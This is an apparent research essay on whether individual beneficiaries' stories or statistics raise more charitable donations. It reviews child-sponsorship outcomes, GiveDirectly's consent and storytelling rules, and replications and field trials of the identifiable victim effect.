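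The anthropologist Ingvild Bjornvold replied that charities could hardly be blamed for putting successes in their marketing, and that making sense of open-ended interviews with every client would be a nightmare. She wanted "no numbers without stories; no stories without numbers". Karnofsky pointed out that he had asked for a representative sample, not every client. He wasn't worried that donors would overlook the stories, since every charity's website already put them first.

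Richmond Wandera, a trustee of Compassion UK and a former sponsored child, drew on his own experience to defend sponsorship after ActionAid's announcement, according to the World Evangelical Alliance. His case is evidence that sponsorship can go well, but a single example can't establish how often it does.

### What happened to children whom Compassion sponsored

Wydick, Glewwe and Rutledge looked for the typical result of sponsorship in *Does International Child Sponsorship Work?* (2013). They used the early enrolment lists of Compassion International, a Christian charity, in Bolivia, Guatemala, India, Kenya, the Philippines and Uganda. The lists included children who had dropped out early, and the researchers found 93.5 percent of the families. They collected data on 10,144 people, of whom 1,860 had been sponsored as children. The rest were siblings of those children or came from other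 families in or near the same villages.

Sponsored children might have done better anyway, because their parents or Compassion had picked the most promising. To deal with this, the researchers used an age limit. When Compassion arrived in a village, only children aged 12 or under could join (11 or under in Uganda and Guatemala). In participating families, children young enough to join had an average of 1.47 more years of schooling than those who were too old. In other families in the same villages the gap was 0.89 years, which reflects the general rise in schooling. The difference is 0.58 years. But only 45.8 percent of the eligible children in participating families had sponsors, against 2.2 percent of the older ones, so the researchers divided 0.58 by 0.436 to estimate the effect of sponsorship itself, which comes to 1.33 years. Estimates that also took account of family background and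 other differences were similar:

| Adult outcome | Without sponsorship | Estimated gain from sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 10.24 | 1.03 to 1.46 years |
| Finished secondary school | 44.9% | 11.6 to 16.5 percentage points |
| Finished higher education | 4.3% | 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points |
| Had a salaried job | 35.7% | 5.1 to 6.3 percentage points |
| Had a white-collar job | 18.7% | 6.5 to 6.7 percentage points |

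In the World Bank's *An International Study of Impacts on Income and Wealth*, the same researchers estimate that sponsorship raised adult income by $13 to $17 a month, from a base of $75. Schooling gains were largest in Uganda and Kenya, but the effect on income was not statistically significant in either country.

This is much better evidence than a selection of success stories, although Compassion did not choose families by lottery and relatives supplied many of the answers. It shows that a scheme marketed through an individual child can greatly benefit that child. It does not justify donor illusions, because Compassion's sponsors were largely right about where their money went. It paid for school fees, health care and about 4,000 hours of activities for each sponsored child. Wydick and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Save the Children and other charities that spend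 sponsors' money on whole villages. But they also cite a randomised experiment on a Dutch sponsorship programme that built classrooms and gave pupils uniforms and textbooks worth less than $10. Its pupils attended school for an extra half-year.

The results also do not refute Singer's argument about where money does the most good. At the $38 a month that Compassion charged around the time of the study, the average sponsorship of 9.3 years would cost about $4,200. GiveWell estimates that saving a young child's life costs close to that amount, though the two figures come from different years.

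### GiveDirectly's rules for stories

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty, takes a middle position. It could easily fill its website with the man who bought a keyboard and now plays paid gigs, or the woman who paid for eye surgery and saw for the first time in two decades. It worries that donors, and governments with far larger budgets, would take such people for typical. It therefore follows three rules, which it joins with "and/or", so that a story need not meet them all:

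- share everything;
- choose recipients at random, or state that the choice was not random and why;
- add data that let readers judge how typical the story is, such as average spending on medical care beside a story about surgery.

The first rule led to GDLive, a public stream of recipients' own accounts. GiveDirectly's *Human stories are not the opposite of data* (2016) describes the stream as unfiltered and unedited. GDLive is close to the booklet Karnofsky wanted. He had also written that he would be impressed if he checked on five random clients and found them doing as well as the chosen successes. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, later reported that GiveDirectly had let him select households at random on a visit to Kenya.

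Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, has been stricter. In *A case for data*, its communications manager, McAnnally-Linz, prefers to give donors study results, even if this means "compromising our marketing instincts". GiveDirectly began with a similar approach, but in *Sharing stories of poverty but not 'poverty porn'* (2023) it admits that it told too few stories in its early years because it thought reporting statistically significant improvements in measures of hunger was enough.

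### Consent and dignity

A truthful picture of a typical recipient can still demean the person in it. Critics use the phrase "poverty porn" for appeals like the Christian Children's Fund advertisements that ran for two decades, in which Sally Struthers walked through a slum and spoke of a child too starved to cry. They object that such images reduce people to their suffering, often without their agreement, to get money from strangers.

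GiveDirectly photographs only people who have signed a plain-language consent form, which staff read aloud to anyone who cannot read it. For years, it used a form so full of legal jargon that its own staff could barely follow it. Staff explain that the cash does not depend on agreeing, and they show recipients examples of online stories because many have only just received their first mobile phone. In 2022, 44 percent declined. This suggests that people feel free to refuse, but it also makes representative stories harder to collect. If people whose plans went badly refuse more often, even a random selection from those who agree will overstate how well recipients did.

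Some agencies now avoid the problem of consent by using AI-generated images of people who don't exist. *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025), published in The Guardian, reported that leading health charities were increasingly using such images because of concerns about consent and cost. Alenichev, a researcher who has collected hundreds of them, objects that they perpetuate the old stereotypes, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025).

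GiveDirectly's minimum standard is to print the first name and country of everyone it photographs, which it often failed to do until 2021. A name makes it harder to treat someone as a stock image of poverty, but neither a name nor a signed consent form fully answers the objection, because an image of one helpless villager also affects how donors see her neighbours, who never gave consent. GiveDirectly disliked other charities' overwrought pictures so much that it sometimes left out the suffering and showed people only after the cash had improved their lives. It now regards this as a mistake, because donors couldn't see how hard those lives had been or how much the money had changed them.

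## Whether one person's story raises more money than numbers

Singer and the charities he criticizes assume that one person's story raises more money than numbers would. If they are wrong, the second-best argument fails, and Singer has less reason to blame the stories.

### Repeating the laboratory experiments

In the Habitat for Humanity study by Small and Loewenstein, the letter raised an average of 60 cents more per person when the charity had already chosen a family, mostly because more people gave (69.5 percent against 56.9 percent). The average gift among donors was similar with either letter, at $4.22 and $4.09.

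In the laboratory game, by contrast, about the same share of students gave something whether or not they had already drawn the other player's number, but the givers who had drawn it gave much more ($4.04 against $2.61). Small and Loewenstein assigned these students to a version of the game in groups of ten rather than individually, so a few unusually generous groups could have produced much of the difference.

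Vu, Molho and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 3,671 people in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, a registered report, which means that the journal agreed to publish it before anyone knew the results. The first experiment compared giving to a predetermined child in need with giving to an undetermined one, and the second compared an identified child with an unidentified one. When people knew how their choice would affect the child, they gave no more to the predetermined or identified child, although Vu and colleagues had predicted that they would. This is stronger evidence than the study of 234 people in Pittsburgh.

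The Habitat donors never learned which family would benefit. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, gave people details about the children and also varied how many needed help. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give towards a drug that cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) and would save either one child or a group of eight. The offers were hypothetical. These are the averages in shekels:

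| What students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Only the last row reliably supports Singer's example of a single sick child who attracted more money than eight. Across all the versions, students offered about as much for one child as for eight. The averages are also noisy. Students who learned the single child's age offered over 40 percent less than those who learned nothing about the child, which no theory of sympathy predicts. But Kogut and Ritov replicated their main result in a later study with real contributions.

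The psychologist Gilad Feldman, with Majumder and others, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, which compared children with and without personal details. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants imagined that they had just earned five dollars and said how much of it they would donate. Neither the personal details, the number of children, nor the combination of the two had a detectable effect. The sample was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the original study found, but the original did not use the five-dollar limit.

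Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the Rokia studies with hypothetical donations and found no effect either. They used partial eta squared, the share of the variation in gifts explained by which appeal people read, after setting aside the variation explained by the experiment's other factors. Their estimate was .000, and the 95 percent confidence interval reached only .003, or about 0.3 percent of that variation.

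Using hypothetical money is a limitation, because people who are not giving up any money may offer much the same amount to anyone. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists only this replication of the paper by Small and colleagues, so it has no repeat of the Rokia studies with real money. The same objection does not apply to replications of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, because the original donations were hypothetical too.

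Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, tried to remove some of the other differences between Rokia's story and the statistics. The statistics had come as bullet points and covered adults as well as children. In their first study, 924 Americans read appeals from an invented charity for poor single mothers. Each appeal described one named woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the millions, and all mentioned the same problems with food, medical care and work. Participants had a chance to win $50 and said how much of it they would donate. A second study, with 1,085 people, combined one person's story or statistics with a photograph, a map or no image. Neither study found a significant difference between one person and many.

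### What the studies show when combined

In 2016 Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 41 effects from 22 experiments. Feldman reports that it found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a beneficiary and how much people helped. If gifts vary as much as they did in the Habitat study, that correlation amounts to a difference of about 23 cents out of five dollars. It also equals a partial eta squared of .0025, which falls inside the interval that Maier and colleagues reported, so their replication cannot rule out an effect of this size.

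Even 23 cents may be an overestimate. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none, and small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so published effects tend to be larger than the real ones. The three largest studies in the meta-analysis found almost no effect, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of .004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found moderate evidence of publication bias. After correcting for it, they estimated a correlation of .002 and found the data about 15 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one.

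The interval for the corrected correlation is 0 to .004. An ordinary estimate would need about a million participants to be that precise. The interval is so narrow because the method averages several statistical models and gave most of the weight to models that assume no effect. The result is better read as strong support for no average effect than as a measurement of a tiny one.

Identifying a beneficiary may work better in some situations than it does on average. Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly in certain studies, such as those that asked for money or showed a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need. Many charity appeals fit that description. Rokia's does too, but the attempt to replicate its result failed.

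Feldman acknowledges that he has a stake in this debate, since he worked on both failed replications and on the reanalysis. He writes that he came to the subject hoping to find a solid phenomenon. Vu's and Hart's teams reached similar results without him. Errors in the wider research on giving are another reason to distrust the older studies. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes how René Bekkers and others at VU Amsterdam reviewed that research. In 13 percent of the papers they could check automatically, a statistical error changed whether a result counted as significant, and 70 percent of those errors favoured the study's own hypothesis.

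The newer experiments also raise a problem for the theory that a story raises money by arousing sympathy. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants, in which details about a child changed how people felt but did not increase what they said they would give. In the first study, people offered an average of $64.20 for Christmas presents for 20 poor children if they saw a picture of one girl, and $72.64 if they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another, people offered significantly less for childhood cancer treatment when the appeal used a personal letter from parents to their child than when it described the hospital's work. Donations in all five studies were hypothetical, so real gifts might follow feelings more closely.

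### Whether donors take any notice of numbers

Feldman argues that researchers often fail to separate whether donors know who a person is from how many people need help. The comparison between Rokia and millions of hungry people changes both.

Donors may notice that someone needs help and give roughly the same amount however many people need it. If a donor gives $2 whether an appeal is for one child or eight, her gift falls from $2 per child to 25 cents. That drop can look like a strong preference for the single child even if she simply ignored the number. This explanation fits Kogut and Ritov's overall result and the later failures to find any difference between one person and many.

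A stronger claim is that people give less as the number in need rises, which researchers call compassion fade. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, reports that larger groups attract less help. The samples average only 140 people, so the literature it covers may have the same problem with publication bias. Feldman's list of mixed findings includes some later experiments with the opposite result. In one, people donated a larger share of their money when more children were affected, and in another, three adults attracted more help than one.

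A donor who gives the same for one child as for eight is still at fault, because this ignores Singer's second step, that it is better to help more people. But the fault would then lie less with the stories than with donors' insensitivity to numbers, and replacing the stories with statistics would not correct it.

A method called unit asking, which uses one person to make donors think about a whole group, may raise more money. Before people decide what to give to the group, the charity asks what they would give to one member of it. Moche and colleagues found that this question raised the average hypothetical gift for a group of 20 children from $47.09 to $89.92. Lake reports that Bekkers and his colleagues also list unit asking among the techniques that have held up when researchers tested them again.

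### Charities' own mailings

Field experiments measure real donations from people who do not know they are being studied. The largest success for a named beneficiary comes from India. Sudhir, Roy and Cherian (2016), in *Do Sympathy Biases Induce Charitable Giving?*, randomly varied letters to about 185,000 people who had not previously donated to HelpAge India, a charity for the elderly that Cherian ran. A letter about a named individual raised 110 percent more than one about an unnamed group, according to INFORMS's *Carefully choosing your words in a fundraising appeal can increase donations* (2016). Rokia's story outraised the statistics in Study 3 by almost exactly the same ratio.

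For *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (2014), Lesner and Rasmussen sent letters to 25,797 previous donors to a charity. Letters about one identifiable person did not raise significantly more than letters about statistical beneficiaries.

The obvious difference between the trials is that the Indian letters went to new donors, but this does not by itself explain Lesner and Rasmussen's result. People who already support a charity may give out of habit or loyalty, whatever the letter contains, but they can also respond to a story. When Sudhir and colleagues wrote to over 100,000 past donors, appeals designed to arouse sympathy raised significantly more from them too. The percentage gain was smaller than for new donors, though the extra money was still substantial. Roy's explanation is that the right words add as much emotion for both groups, while new donors start with much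 less sympathy for the cause.

The country may matter, because a name can tell Indian readers a good deal about a person. HelpAge raised 55 percent more when the person in need shared the donor's religion than when they did not. Spears, in an article on charitable giving in India, argues that identifying the person should help less when they belong to a low-ranking caste, since people often feel little sympathy for members of such castes. The doubling may therefore depend on whom the charity named, and it is little guide to how donors would respond to a photograph of a distant foreign child.

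The comparison letters also differed. HelpAge compared a named person with an unnamed group, so its result does not show that a story outperforms statistics. It also does not show whether the number of people or their anonymity mattered, because both changed together. If statistics move donors as little as the sympathy theory implies, Lesner and Rasmussen should have found the larger gap, since their comparison letter focused on statistical beneficiaries. A well-written statistical letter might narrow that gap, as might emotional language in both versions.

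Chance could explain part of the disagreement. Gifts by post vary so much in size that even large trials measure average amounts poorly. Karlan and Wood sent 34,673 letters in a comparable American trial, reported in *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2014), but the margin of error for the difference between two versions was still 27 percent of the average gift, or 14 percent after they capped the largest gifts at $1,000. If gifts varied as much in Lesner and Rasmussen's smaller trial, the researchers could easily have missed a gain of 10 percent, though probably not a doubling.

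Lesner and Rasmussen also found some evidence that receiving a letter reduced what people gave to other campaigns, at the same time or later, so some of the money an appeal raises may not be new. This effect did not differ between the story and the statistics, so it is not evidence that stories divert more money than other appeals do.

### Adding evidence to a story

Karlan and Wood tested whether a charity's fundraising letter would raise more if it included evidence that the charity's programme worked. Every version of the letter told one woman's story, so the trial did not compare a story with statistics. The charity, Freedom from Hunger, supports small loans and business training for poor women. It sent the letters to previous donors in June 2007 and October 2008.

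In 2007, donors read a letter about Sebastiana, a widow with nine children in the high Andes who had received a $64 loan and some training. One version ended with her dream of owning a little land and her young son running up to hug her. The other replaced that ending with studies in Peru that used "rigorous scientific methodologies" and found that women who received business training as well as loans earned higher profits. The 2008 letter was about Rita, and its research version reported that profits were 16 percent higher among women offered the programme, and 27 percent higher in bad months.

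Across both mailings, 17.4 percent of the letters brought in a gift, and including the evidence changed that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It did not significantly change the average amount either. In Study 3 of the Rokia experiments, by contrast, statistics reduced gifts to her by nearly a dollar. But those statistics described how many people were hungry, while Freedom from Hunger's evidence described how well its work succeeded.

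People who had given more in the past did respond to the evidence. Karlan and Wood's estimates imply that it raised the chance of a gift by roughly two percentage points for someone whose last donation was $50, and lowered it by about one point for someone who had last given $10. Karlan and Wood explain the difference by donors' motives. People who care about results give more when they learn that a programme works, and tend to make larger gifts to fewer charities. Others give for the pleasure of giving, which economists call warm glow, and research findings may reduce that pleasure.

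This is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. When Karlan and Wood divided donors into four groups by the size of their last gift, the effect was not statistically significant in any group. Larger donors may also differ in education or wealth, which they could measure only by neighbourhood. The economist David Reinstein, in *Analytical (impact) information → generosity*, adds that Karlan and Wood had not registered the split between large and small donors in advance. Researchers who try many ways of dividing a sample will sometimes find a pattern by chance.

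Reinstein also criticizes the design because the charity removed emotional text when it added the evidence. Readers who learned about the Peruvian studies did not read about Sebastiana's son hugging her, and in the 2008 letter a paragraph about Rita's five hungry children appeared only in the version without research. The evidence might have raised donations while the loss of the emotional passage reduced them, leaving an average effect close to zero. Small donors might likewise have reacted to the missing hug rather than to the research. A fairer test would keep the whole story and add the evidence. Some of the 2008 letters also credited the research to Yale, so donors could have responded to the university's name. None of the letters gave the good done per dollar, the figure GiveWell cares about most.

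In six experiments that Reinstein ran with Bergh, mostly online, participants could donate bonuses they had received. The researchers varied whether an appeal included an image of an identified person and whether it included information about the charity's efficiency or results. Images made people more likely to donate and more likely to give the whole bonus. The information had no effect on giving and did not weaken the effect of the images. The choice of image may also matter. In one experiment, an image of a blind girl who looked African seemed to increase giving to a charity that fights river blindness and reduce giving to one that provides guide dogs, though neither change was statistically significant.

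How much good a charity claims to do may matter more than whether it presents evidence. Reinstein describes a study by Mulesky in which people divided a hypothetical $100 between a named health charity and an unspecified alternative. They gave the most to the named charity when they read that it saved a life for every $150, a figure far below GiveWell's estimates. A more realistic figure of $2,000 did not increase giving significantly compared with no information, although the study could not rule out a gain of almost 15 percentage points.
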